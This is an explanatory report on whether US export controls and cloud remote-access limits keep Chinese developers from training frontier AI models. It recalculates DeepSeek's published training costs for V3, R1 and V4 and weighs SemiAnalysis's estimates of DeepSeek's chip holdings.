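# Whether US limits on cloud access stop China from training frontier AI models: the evidence since DeepSeek's cost claims

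## What the restrictions cover and what would count as success

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips best suited to artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has revised the limits repeatedly. Until late 2026 they applied mainly to physical chips, so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent time on the same chip in a data centre in Malaysia or Japan. In November 2026 BIS moved to close that route for large users. It is still unclear whether this stops Chinese developers from training frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability available at the time.

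### Training, inference and renting

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, software repeatedly has the model predict pieces of text, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly. Developers measure the computation used in training in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Nvidia's B200, a chip that US developers use widely, performs 2,250 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one B200 about 1,400 years. Ten thousand B200s would take about seven weeks, and somewhat longer in practice because chips rarely hold their peak speed.

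Developers therefore split the work across thousands of chips in a cluster. Each chip handles a share of the text or of the model, and the chips must keep exchanging results. Slow links leave expensive chips idle, so US officials at first regulated link speed as well as chip speed.

Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. A few chips can often handle one request, but a service with hundreds of millions of users may need more chips in total than training the model did. Processing speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory) usually limits inference, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). "Compute" means the computing power used for both, and analysts measure it in chips, operations or chip-hours. A thousand chips running for a day supply 24,000 chip-hours.

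Cloud companies rent out time on their chips over the internet. A customer sends code and data, trains a model in the provider's data center, and downloads the resulting parameters. Export lawyers call this remote access. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, judges it more than sufficient for training frontier models.

The rules treated buying chips and renting them very differently. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its offices in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement. A seller thus needed a licence to supply H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but the subsidiary could rent them from a Singaporean owner without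 one. Tan points out that it could also rent them inside the United States, because a sale to a data centre on US soil is not an export.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, BIS warned exporters in May 2025 that they might break existing law by supplying a data centre when they had reason to know that a Chinese customer would put the chips to a prohibited use. Because the warning depended on what the exporter knew, it was much narrower than a general ban on renting chips.

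### Units and chips

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs just under 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. If a chip can calculate at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest result.

Analysts who add up a company's or country's chips often use the H100-equivalent (H100e) instead, which compares chips by peak 8-bit speed alone. A hundred H20s, at 0.15 H100e each, make 15 H100e. The two measures mostly agree, except on the newest hardware. The B300 has 3.5 times the TPP of an H100 but only about 2.4 times its 8-bit speed, because the B300 runs 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic. The lower ratio is the better guide for training as long as developers train mostly at 8 bits or more.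 In December 2025, the Institute for Progress believed that they did.

A model's final-run cost is the market rental price of the chip-hours used in the run that produced the released version. For example, a run that uses 1,000 chips for 1,000 hours at $2 per chip-hour costs $2 million. The final-run cost excludes research, failed runs, staff and hardware purchases.

Nvidia designs most of the chips at issue. The A100 came out in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, and the B200 and B300 belong to the later Blackwell generation. Nvidia made two others because of the controls. The H800 is an H100 with slower links to other chips, and the H20 is a far slower chip designed to fall below a later, stricter limit. The H20 and B300 figures below are calculated from ratios in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*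 (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), and the B200 figure is calculated from its 16-bit speed.

| Chip | TPP | H100e | Direct sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | just above 4,800 | 0.3 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 1 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 1 | Lawful until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 0.15 | Only with a licence since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 1 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
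| B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 | Restricted |
| B300 | 56,000 | 2.4 | Restricted |

A developer can compensate for weaker chips by linking more of them. The Institute for Progress estimated that a Chinese developer could build a training cluster of H200s that matches the power of a US cluster of B300s, at 8-bit precision, for about 50% more money. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists this workaround among the factors underestimated in the 2022 controls. Limits on chip quality mostly raise the price of a training run, and a hard ceiling would also require a limit on the number of chips.

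### The controls since 2022

- October 2022: BIS restricted chips that had both a TPP of 4,800 or more and links of at least 600 gigabytes a second, which shut out the A100 and H100. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a substitute. Instead, according to Allen, in *DeepSeek*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links and sold the result lawfully as the A800. The H800 also met the limit through slower links.
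- October 2023: With the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency tightened the thresholds and ended sales of the A800 and H800. In the year before, Nvidia's total sales to China had passed $9 billion.
- January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, set out a worldwide licensing system with caps on the computing power that most countries could import, and with limits on Chinese access through third parties, cloud services included. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS never enforced it.
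- April 2025: BIS required a licence for the H20 and at first refused Nvidia one. The administration reversed course in July, according to Becher, in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a payment to the US government, which Del Sozzo and colleagues give as 25% of sales. BIS carried this out a month later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000.
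- November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for chips bound for overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of compute to companies from certain countries.

Those countries are Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, a US list of states under an arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The agency's January 2026 rule required exporters to list remote users from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Nearly all the evidence about rented chips and the models trained on them concerns China, so it may not apply to a Russian or Iranian developer with less money and fewer chips at home.

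### Three standards of success

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose parent is the trading firm High-Flyer, released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, rated it roughly level with OpenAI's o1, released the previous September. DeepSeek said the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost less than $6 million and used about 2,000 chips, while Meta had used more than 16,000 for its latest system. The reported cost shocked investors, who worried especially about Nvidia, and US technology shares fell. Many commentators in the US and China concluded that the export controls had failed.

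That conclusion went further than the evidence supported, because DeepSeek had acquired most of its training chips while Nvidia could still lawfully sell them to China. Its success exposed a gap in the 2022 thresholds and showed how much a skilled team could do with a modest cluster. It was much weaker evidence about what happens to a developer when a limit actually constrains it. Sheehan and Winter-Levy similarly argued that DeepSeek had cast doubt on the hope that controls could keep China from training any highly capable frontier system, but had not undermined the more modest hope of slowing the spread of powerful AI through China's economy and military.

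"Success" can mean at least three things. Prevention means that no developer under the restriction trains a frontier model. This is the most demanding standard and the easiest to refute, because a single such model trained after the restriction took hold is enough. Delay means that a developer finishes a model later than it would have with unrestricted access. Testing this requires estimating the earlier date, which nobody can observe. A gap of eight months between the best US and Chinese models does not show an eight-month delay, because some gap might have existed anyway. Reduction means fewer or smaller training runs. A developer might still release one excellent model after running fewer experiments, and then serve fewer customers.

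The standards overlap. A model that only matches the best from two years earlier is no longer at the frontier, so a long enough delay amounts to prevention. The delay required depends on how closely a model must match the best to count as frontier, and on how fast the best models are improving.

US policy has never settled on one of the three. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, one aim of the 2022 and 2023 rules was to "choke off China's access to the future of AI", which sounds like prevention. The Congressional Research Service describes the goal as slowing China's development of competitive capabilities, which is delay. In the remote-access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the restrictions would "undermine the ability" of the companies concerned to train advanced models on US chips. Either fewer training runs or a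 complete stop would fit that wording. The vagueness may suit the agency, but it also lets supporters and critics reach opposite verdicts on the same Chinese model, using standards the other side doesn't accept.

### What any claim of success needs

A claim that limits on cloud access work, by whichever standard, needs three links to hold.

The restriction has to be enforced, meaning that data centres actually refuse, or lose, the customers it covers. Tan notes that a renter can evade such a rule by hiding behind a shell company, or by spreading a job over several data centres so that its full size isn't visible at any one of them. Physical chips can also be diverted, which means that lawfully sold chips leave approved channels, as when a Malaysian buyer resells servers it had promised to keep. Diversion becomes smuggling when the chips enter China in breach of US controls.

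For a restriction to succeed, the developer must also be unable to replace the compute it loses. Possible substitutes include H200s bought under licence, Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips, and chips rented inside the United States. A restriction that only moves a training run from Johor to Inner Mongolia may do little more than delay the run and raise its cost.

Finally, compute has to be what limits the developer. Losing chips may barely slow a company that is short of good data or experienced researchers. Better algorithms and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) can also let a developer do more with the same number of chips.

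Each of these links is a matter of degree. If a developer has 100 units of compute, 40 of them rented abroad, and enforcement removes 30 of those, replacing 10 would leave it with 80. If it was using all 100, it has to cut some of its work. It might serve fewer customers and keep its main training run intact, and the next model could then arrive on schedule. If it instead cut the experiments that come before the main run, the model would probably arrive later or be worse. Stopping the developer from training a frontier model would take a far larger loss, one that left it unable to complete a frontier-sized run even with all its remaining chips.

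## DeepSeek's published training costs, recalculated

The amount of compute a restriction has to take away depends on how much a strong model needs. DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for V3, released in December 2024, and outsiders can check most of them with a few multiplications. The arithmetic supports the famous figure of under $6 million as the cost of one training run, but it can't show what DeepSeek spent before that run.

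### The V3 cost table

DeepSeek trained V3 in three stages. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, took nearly all the compute. Context extension then taught it to handle longer inputs, up to 128,000 tokens. Post-training turned the result into a usable assistant, partly with example answers and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and software adjusts it to make good ones more likely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip-hours for each stage on Nvidia's H800 and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

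| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The reported chip-hours agree with DeepSeek's other figures. The company reported using 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens and training on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of 2.664 million chip-hours. On its cluster of 2,048 H800s, that takes 54 days. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives the cluster's speed as 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens also take 54 days. The match makes an accidental error unlikely, but because both numbers come from DeepSeek, it doesn't rule out figures invented to agree with each other.

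The dollar figures are softer. DeepSeek described the cluster as its own, so $2 an hour is an estimate of what similar chips would have cost to rent, and nobody need have paid it. DeepSeek also warned that the costs cover "only the official training" and leave out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment retrains a model with one component changed or removed, to measure what that component contributes.)

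The $5.576 million includes post-training, which has its own row in the table, although commentators often say it doesn't. That row is tiny because V3 acquired part of its reasoning ability by distillation from an internal model of the R1 series, and the table leaves out the chip-hours DeepSeek spent training that model.

Another mistake is to treat the $5.6 million as an outside estimate, when it is DeepSeek's own figure. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research assistants, gives an example in which an automated checker labelled the figure a community estimate that the V3 paper did not report. A human annotator had accepted the statement being checked, but the paper's final judgement agreed with the checker. The statement was still wrong, because it put the chip-hours a thousand times too high.

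### From tokens to operations

An outsider without DeepSeek's logs can still estimate how many operations V3's pre-training needed and check whether the chips DeepSeek says it used could have performed them in the time it claims.

The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. To process one token, a chip performs two operations per active parameter, multiplying it by an input and adding the result to a running total. Learning from the error means working backwards through the model, which takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to six.

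"Active" matters because V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its 671 billion parameters sit in separate sub-networks called experts, and in each of these layers a router sends every token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. Only 37 billion parameters therefore take part in processing any given token. The calculation is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training come to about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the operations by the chip-seconds gives an average of 343 trillion operations per second on each chip.

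Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI models, calculated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's training run achieved about 23% of its chips' peak speed. It assumed that DeepSeek had the PCIe version of the H800, a plug-in card with a peak of 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Zhao and colleagues later wrote that DeepSeek uses the faster SXM version, which mounts directly on the server's board. Its peak is close to 2,000 trillion, like the H100's, so the share drops to about 17%.

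Zhao and colleagues reported 39%, which is consistent with this estimate because they calculated it differently. They included the operations of the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another. The shortcut omits these operations, and counting them raises the speed to 385 trillion operations per second. They also compared that speed with the chip's 16-bit peak, which is half its 8-bit peak. V3 did most of its multiplications at 8 bits but kept some sensitive steps at higher precision, so the fairest comparison is with a value between the two peaks.

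| Method | Speed per chip (trillion operations a second) | Assumed peak | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, PCIe card, 8-bit (Epoch AI) | 343 | 1,500 | 23% |
| Shortcut, SXM module, 8-bit | 343 | 1,980 | 17% |
| With attention, SXM module, 8-bit | 385 | 1,980 | 19% |
| With attention, SXM module, 16-bit (Zhao and colleagues) | 385 | 989 | 39% |

### Why the figure is plausible

If DeepSeek had understated its chip-hours by a large factor, the implied speed would probably look unrealistically high. SXM chips running continuously at peak speed would have needed about 460,000 chip-hours for pre-training, and DeepSeek reported nearly six times that. A claim of 500,000 chip-hours would have implied 92% of peak speed, which would be very hard to believe for a cluster of thousands of chips.

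Epoch AI found the run surprisingly expensive for a model of this design and traced the cost to communication. In a mixture of experts, each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold the chosen experts, and the results have to travel back. Epoch AI estimated that if all this traffic had used the slower links between servers, sending the data to the experts in the forward pass would alone have taken 11 days. Adding the returned results and the traffic from the backward pass, when the model learns, the total could have been longer than the whole 55-day run.

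DeepSeek reduced the traffic between servers by sending each token to at most four of them, and had chips calculate while they exchanged much of the remaining data. It still had to devote up to 20 of the processing units on each H800 to moving data. The export controls made this harder because the links between chips in the same server run at 400 gigabytes a second on an H800, compared with 900 on an H100.

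Other developers' figures support the same conclusion. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the chip-hours used to train several openly documented models. Olmo 3.1, an American model with 32 billion parameters, took about 1.376 million H100 hours for 6.1 trillion tokens. Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, took about 6 million H200 hours for some 15 trillion tokens. Neither is a mixture of experts, so all their parameters count as active. The same shortcut gives 236 trillion operations per chip-second for Olmo and 292 trillion for Apertus, compared with 343 trillion for V3. The chips used for all three models have the same peak speed. The Olmo and Apertus totals may include later training stages, in which case their real speeds were somewhat higher. V3's higher speed is about what one might expect from a skilled team training mostly at 8 bits. According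 to Zhao and colleagues, no large open model had been trained that way before.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated V3's token count instead of using DeepSeek's figure. It applied a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, which suggests 13.4 trillion tokens for a model with 671 billion parameters. From this it predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. The match with DeepSeek's figures may be partly luck, since the rule comes from work on models that use all their parameters for every token. Still, the paper seems right to conclude that V3 fits known relationships between model size, data and compute, and that its price can be explained without a secret method.

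V3's quality made many people suspicious of DeepSeek's cost claims. V3 clearly beat Meta's Llama 3 70B on benchmarks, even though Llama took about twice as much compute to train. Epoch AI attributed the difference to better algorithms, noting that Llama 3 lacked many of V3's design improvements, and thought better training data might also have helped.

### What the calculation cannot show

The check shows that 2.664 million H800 hours would have been enough to pre-train V3, but it can't rule out that DeepSeek used more than it reported. Twice as many hours would imply a slower, less efficient run, which is also possible.

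The recalculation also can't identify the chips, because an H100 and an H800 have the same peak speed and a run on H100s would produce identical numbers. DeepSeek's engineering is better evidence that it used H800s. The company avoided tensor parallelism, a way of splitting each layer's calculation across chips that depends on very fast links inside a server, and it designed the routing of tokens around the H800's ratio of link speeds. Zhao and colleagues explained these choices in detail, and DeepSeek has published much of the code. A team with plenty of H100s would have had little reason to go to this trouble. This is good circumstantial evidence that the V3 cluster used H800s, but it doesn't show what other chips the company owned.

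Zhao and colleagues wrote that the cluster's network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" DeepSeek installed just over two thousand. They did not name the constraints, and the remark concerns only one network. It is relevant to export controls because it suggests that DeepSeek would have built a larger network if it could.

The number of earlier runs is also unknown, although DeepSeek's papers allow a rough calculation for one experiment. Before committing to 8-bit training, DeepSeek tested it on two smaller models, of roughly 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, for about a trillion tokens each, and compared the results with 16-bit versions. Zhao and colleagues put the computation needed to train V2, which the larger test model resembled, at 155 billion operations per token, against 250 billion for V3. If DeepSeek trained both versions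 of the larger model from scratch, the pair took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% of V3's pre-training. At V3's speed, that is some 220,000 chip-hours, or about $450,000. The warning about prior research therefore covers a significant expense, even for this one test.

### R1: from $1 million to $294,000

DeepSeek built R1 from V3's pre-trained base. It first trained a trial model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. It then filtered and rewrote R1-Zero's answers to create training examples, and combined these with further reinforcement learning to produce R1.

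DeepSeek gave no cost for any of this when it released R1 in January 2025, so Epoch AI estimated it. Charts in the R1 paper showed about 8,000 training steps and answers averaging around 4,000 tokens. Epoch AI took the other settings, 1,024 questions per step and 64 attempts per question, from an earlier DeepSeek paper. Multiplied together, these give about 2.1 trillion tokens of generated text. Generating a token and learning from it takes about 8 operations per active parameter instead of 6, because V3's attention mechanism needs more computation at that length. That comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which at V3's training speed takes some 500,000 chip-hours and costs $1 million. Epoch AI was unsure of the settings and of the cost of the later stages, so it kept $1 million as its guess for everything after V3, thinking it equally likely to be too high or too low.

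It was too high. DeepSeek disclosed the costs in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) breaks them down as follows, again at $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chips and time | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 chips, about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 chips, about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
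| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Epoch AI was nearly right about the duration. It expected text generation for R1-Zero to take seven or eight days, and the whole stage took a little over eight. Its error was mostly in the number of chips, because it had the 2,048-chip V3 cluster in mind and DeepSeek used a quarter of that. Reinforcement learning steps have to run one after another, so the number of steps and the length of the answers largely determine how long the run lasts. The number of answers per step determines how many chips the run can keep busy. Epoch AI's borrowed settings, which it had named as its biggest source of uncertainty, implied about 65,000 answers per step. At V3's training speed, 101,000 chip-hours would cover only about 13,000 answers per step. The real number was probably lower still, since chips usually run further below their peak when generating text than when pre-training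 a model.

Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, has reported a cost similar to R1's. It ran the reinforcement learning for its M1 model, which has 46 billion active parameters, on 512 H800s for three weeks, at a cost of $530,000 according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*. Both figures are self-reported, but R1's no longer looks like an outlier.

Press reports that gave $294,000 as the cost of R1 left out the base model. Adding V3's pre-training and context extension brings the total to about $5.86 million, or 20 times as much. The total still excludes preparatory work, such as DeepSeek's trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, run on A100s before it scaled up to R1. The 8-bit test described above probably cost more than all the training that turned V3 into R1.

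### How the rental price changes the result

Because DeepSeek multiplied chip-hours by a single price, anyone who prefers another price can substitute it.

| Price per H800 hour | V3 | R1's additional training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2.8 million | $0.15 million | $2.9 million |
| $2 | $5.6 million | $0.29 million | $5.9 million |
| $3 | $8.4 million | $0.44 million | $8.8 million |
| $4 | $11.2 million | $0.59 million | $11.7 million |

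Two dollars per GPU hour was a conventional assumption. MiniMax's figures imply about $2.05 per H800 hour, and Olmo 3.1's imply $2.00 per H100 hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* assumed a lower price per operation, equivalent to about $1.16 an hour, so it put V3 at $2.9 million despite predicting nearly the same number of hours. All of these rates are assumptions rather than prices from rental contracts.

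V3's chip-hours would have to be priced at $20 each to make the run ten times as expensive. If DeepSeek spent far more than it reported, the difference must come mainly from additional chip-hours or from costs other than chip time. The company's total spending was certainly much larger than the cost of one run. Chip-hours are more useful than dollars for judging a restriction on chips. By that measure, V3 needed the equivalent of about 2,000 H100s for eight weeks, regardless of price.

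### V4: a compute estimate without a cost

DeepSeek released V4 as a preview in 2026. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* pointed out that it was the company's first new architecture since V3. R1, V3.1 and V3.2 all used V3's design, so the 2024 cost table gave outsiders a starting point for estimating their training costs, but V4 requires a new estimate from scratch.

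V4 comes in two sizes, both mixtures of experts. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the number of active parameters and training tokens for each, which is enough to estimate training compute with the shortcut.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training FLOP | Relative to V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.8 |
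| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.0 |

V4-Pro thus took about three times as much pre-training compute as V3, and the two V4 models together took nearly four times as much. These figures are probably underestimates because the shortcut ignores attention. DeepSeek trained V4 on sequences of up to a million tokens, and attention can take up a large share of the compute at such lengths, even with the more efficient version DeepSeek designed for V4.

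V4's training run was also less smooth than V3's, for which DeepSeek reported no rollbacks to an earlier state. V4's run had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error. DeepSeek responded by rolling back and switching on a stabilising method that slowed training by about 20% while active. The company said the method added negligible overhead overall.

Post-training compute is a bigger unknown. For V3, post-training took 5,000 chip-hours. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each with its own round of reinforcement learning, then distilled more than ten of them into a single model. The FLOP figures above exclude all of this work, and DeepSeek did not publish chip-hours for it.

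DeepSeek described V4's infrastructure and training without giving the number of chip-hours, the number or type of chips it trained on, or any price. It mentioned testing one communication technique on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but that doesn't establish which it used to train the model.

At V3's speed, V4-Pro's pre-training would have taken roughly three times V3's hours, or about 7.9 million H800 hours. That would cost nearly $16 million at $2 an hour and occupy the 2,048-chip cluster for more than five months. DeepSeek may well have used a larger cluster, which would change the duration, or faster chips, which would also change the number of hours and the price.

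Recalculating the cost of V4 is a much weaker check than recalculating the cost of V3. DeepSeek published both the size of V3's training run and the hours it took, so outsiders could test one figure against the other. For V4 they have only the size of the run, which is consistent with almost any cost, depending on the chip speed and rental price assumed. Without the missing details, they also can't use the technical report to test the allegation that DeepSeek trained V4 on restricted chips.

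## DeepSeek's total spending, and what cheap training means for export controls

The chip-hours in V3's final training run, which DeepSeek priced at $5.576 million, were a small part of what the company spent. It also needed its own chips, electricity to run them all year, and compute for failed experiments. The best-known estimate of these wider costs comes from *DeepSeek Debates*, published on 31 January 2025 by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry consultancy. It put DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. News sites soon treated these numbers as contradicting DeepSeek's figure, though they measure different costs.

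### How SemiAnalysis reached $1.6 billion

The estimate is based on a count of chips. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. DeepSeek shares them with High-Flyer, and the two companies use them at several sites for trading, research, training and inference. According to heise's *DeepSeek: V3 development is said to have been much more expensive*, the $1.6 billion also covers 10,000 older A100s. The total includes servers but not salaries, and averages about $27,000 for each of the 60,000 chips.

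| Chip | SemiAnalysis's count | H100e | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,000 | DeepSeek's engineers described the cluster |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | DeepSeek reported using 2,048 for V3 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | US officials and Nvidia disagree |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Lawful to buy at the time |
| Total | 60,000 | 27,500 | |

The evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others. The A100s are certain, because *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, describes a cluster of 10,000. DeepSeek has confirmed about a fifth of the H800s. Patel and colleagues wrote of "orders for many more" H20s, so some of the 30,000 may not have arrived. The H100s are the most disputed, since Nvidia could not lawfully sell them to China. US officials alleged that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of them, while Nvidia said the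 company had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to a Reuters story carried by CTV News.

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes the chip count to anonymous industry sources. The University of Virginia's NSDPI (2025) called the reports of 50,000 Hopper chips "unsubstantiated", which is fair for the total but too harsh for some of its parts. These doubts also apply to the dollar figure, which depends on the number of chips. Without the H100s, it would fall by roughly a sixth. Patel and colleagues were more confident of a lower figure, that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

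The original R1 paper gave no compute figures, and Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek left them out deliberately because they would have revealed more chips than it had publicly suggested. The figures DeepSeek published eight months later weakened that inference, since they described a job that was small even for the V3 cluster. DeepSeek reported these figures itself, but they fit the published design of the run and give no sign of undisclosed chips.

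### Two misreadings

An inaccurate version of the chip count was circulating before the SemiAnalysis article. Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and heise suggested that he had confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei corrected the same mistake, which he had made in interviews. He thought the correction didn't change the situation much, but the mistake roughly doubles DeepSeek's computing power, since the 50,000 Hoppers in SemiAnalysis's breakdown are equivalent to 24,500 H100s.

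The other misreading is that the estimate refutes DeepSeek's training cost figure. TechSpot asked whether DeepSeek had really created its model so cheaply and answered that "SemiAnalysis claims that it didn't". Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* said the finding undermined the idea that DeepSeek had reinvented AI training with dramatically lower investment. Patel and colleagues invited this misreading by calling the $6 million headline "wrong", although they then explained that they objected to treating part of the cost as the whole.

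Both figures can be right. Ten thousand H800s supply 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and V3's reported run took about 3% of that.

| Amount | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | Chip time that turned V3 into R1, at rental prices | DeepSeek |
| $5.576 million | Chip time in V3's final run, at rental prices | DeepSeek |
| Over $500 million | Hardware bought over the company's history | Patel and colleagues |
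| $1.6 billion | Servers for 60,000 chips shared with High-Flyer | Patel and colleagues |
| $944 million | Operating those servers | Patel and colleagues |

None of these figures is the full cost of developing V3, which would include failed experiments and a fair share of the hardware. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports estimates of that cost ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The range is wide partly because estimators have to decide how much of a shared cluster's cost to assign to one model.

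DeepSeek's $6 million figure covers one training run, but it is often compared with American companies' entire budgets, which run to billions. Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, wrote that training its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model cost "a few $10M's". On that basis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost several times as much to train as DeepSeek's V3, rather than the hundreds of times that the popular comparison suggests.

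### When DeepSeek got its chips

High-Flyer bought its A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted them. According to CSIS, only four other companies in China had as many at the time, all big technology firms. The H800s came in the year after October 2022, when Nvidia could still legally sell them to China. The Decoder reports that Nvidia confirmed the chips used for R1 were delivered before the restrictions took effect.

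DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024, about a year after H800 sales ended. Chips work for years, so a company can keep using the ones it bought before a sales ban.

V3 is therefore a test of the first version of the chip controls, which did not work as intended. Government sources told CSIS that officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much slower chip from 2017. Officials understood by December 2022 that the A800 and H800 had spoiled this plan, but they did not change the rule until October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on the far faster H800s, so nobody has seen what it could have done with V100s.

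V3 provides almost no evidence about limits on remote access, because DeepSeek reported training it on its own cluster. One reason to own a cluster, according to An and colleagues, is that renting from a cloud provider for about two years can cost as much as buying a dedicated cluster. A Chinese company doesn't have that choice if it wants chips it can't lawfully buy.

DeepSeek could keep using its H800s long after Nvidia stopped selling them, whereas a customer who rents chips loses access to them when the contract ends. A limit on renting might therefore work faster than the sales bans did, provided the customer can't find another supplier.

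### The case that chip denial is futile

Keeping the best chips from a company may seem pointless if it can train a strong model on 2,000 second-rate ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites DeepSeek as showing that better algorithms can overcome hardware limits. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) is useful because it compares one final training run with another. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million H100 GPU hours, or 11 times as many.

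Most of that difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which the Llama model lacks and any developer can adopt. Zhao and colleagues put the training computation at 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for the Llama model, nearly ten times as much. If the two models trained on similar amounts of text, the design accounts for nearly the whole saving.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that export controls cannot completely prevent targeted countries from building near-frontier models. That was true in 2024, because two thousand chips are too few for any export regime to find reliably, and DeepSeek had bought its chips openly.

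Better algorithms are even harder to withhold than chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training techniques used in Llama 3 and V3 and estimated how much compute researchers needed to develop each one. Either a cap of eight H100s or a cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of them. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett concluded that US controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

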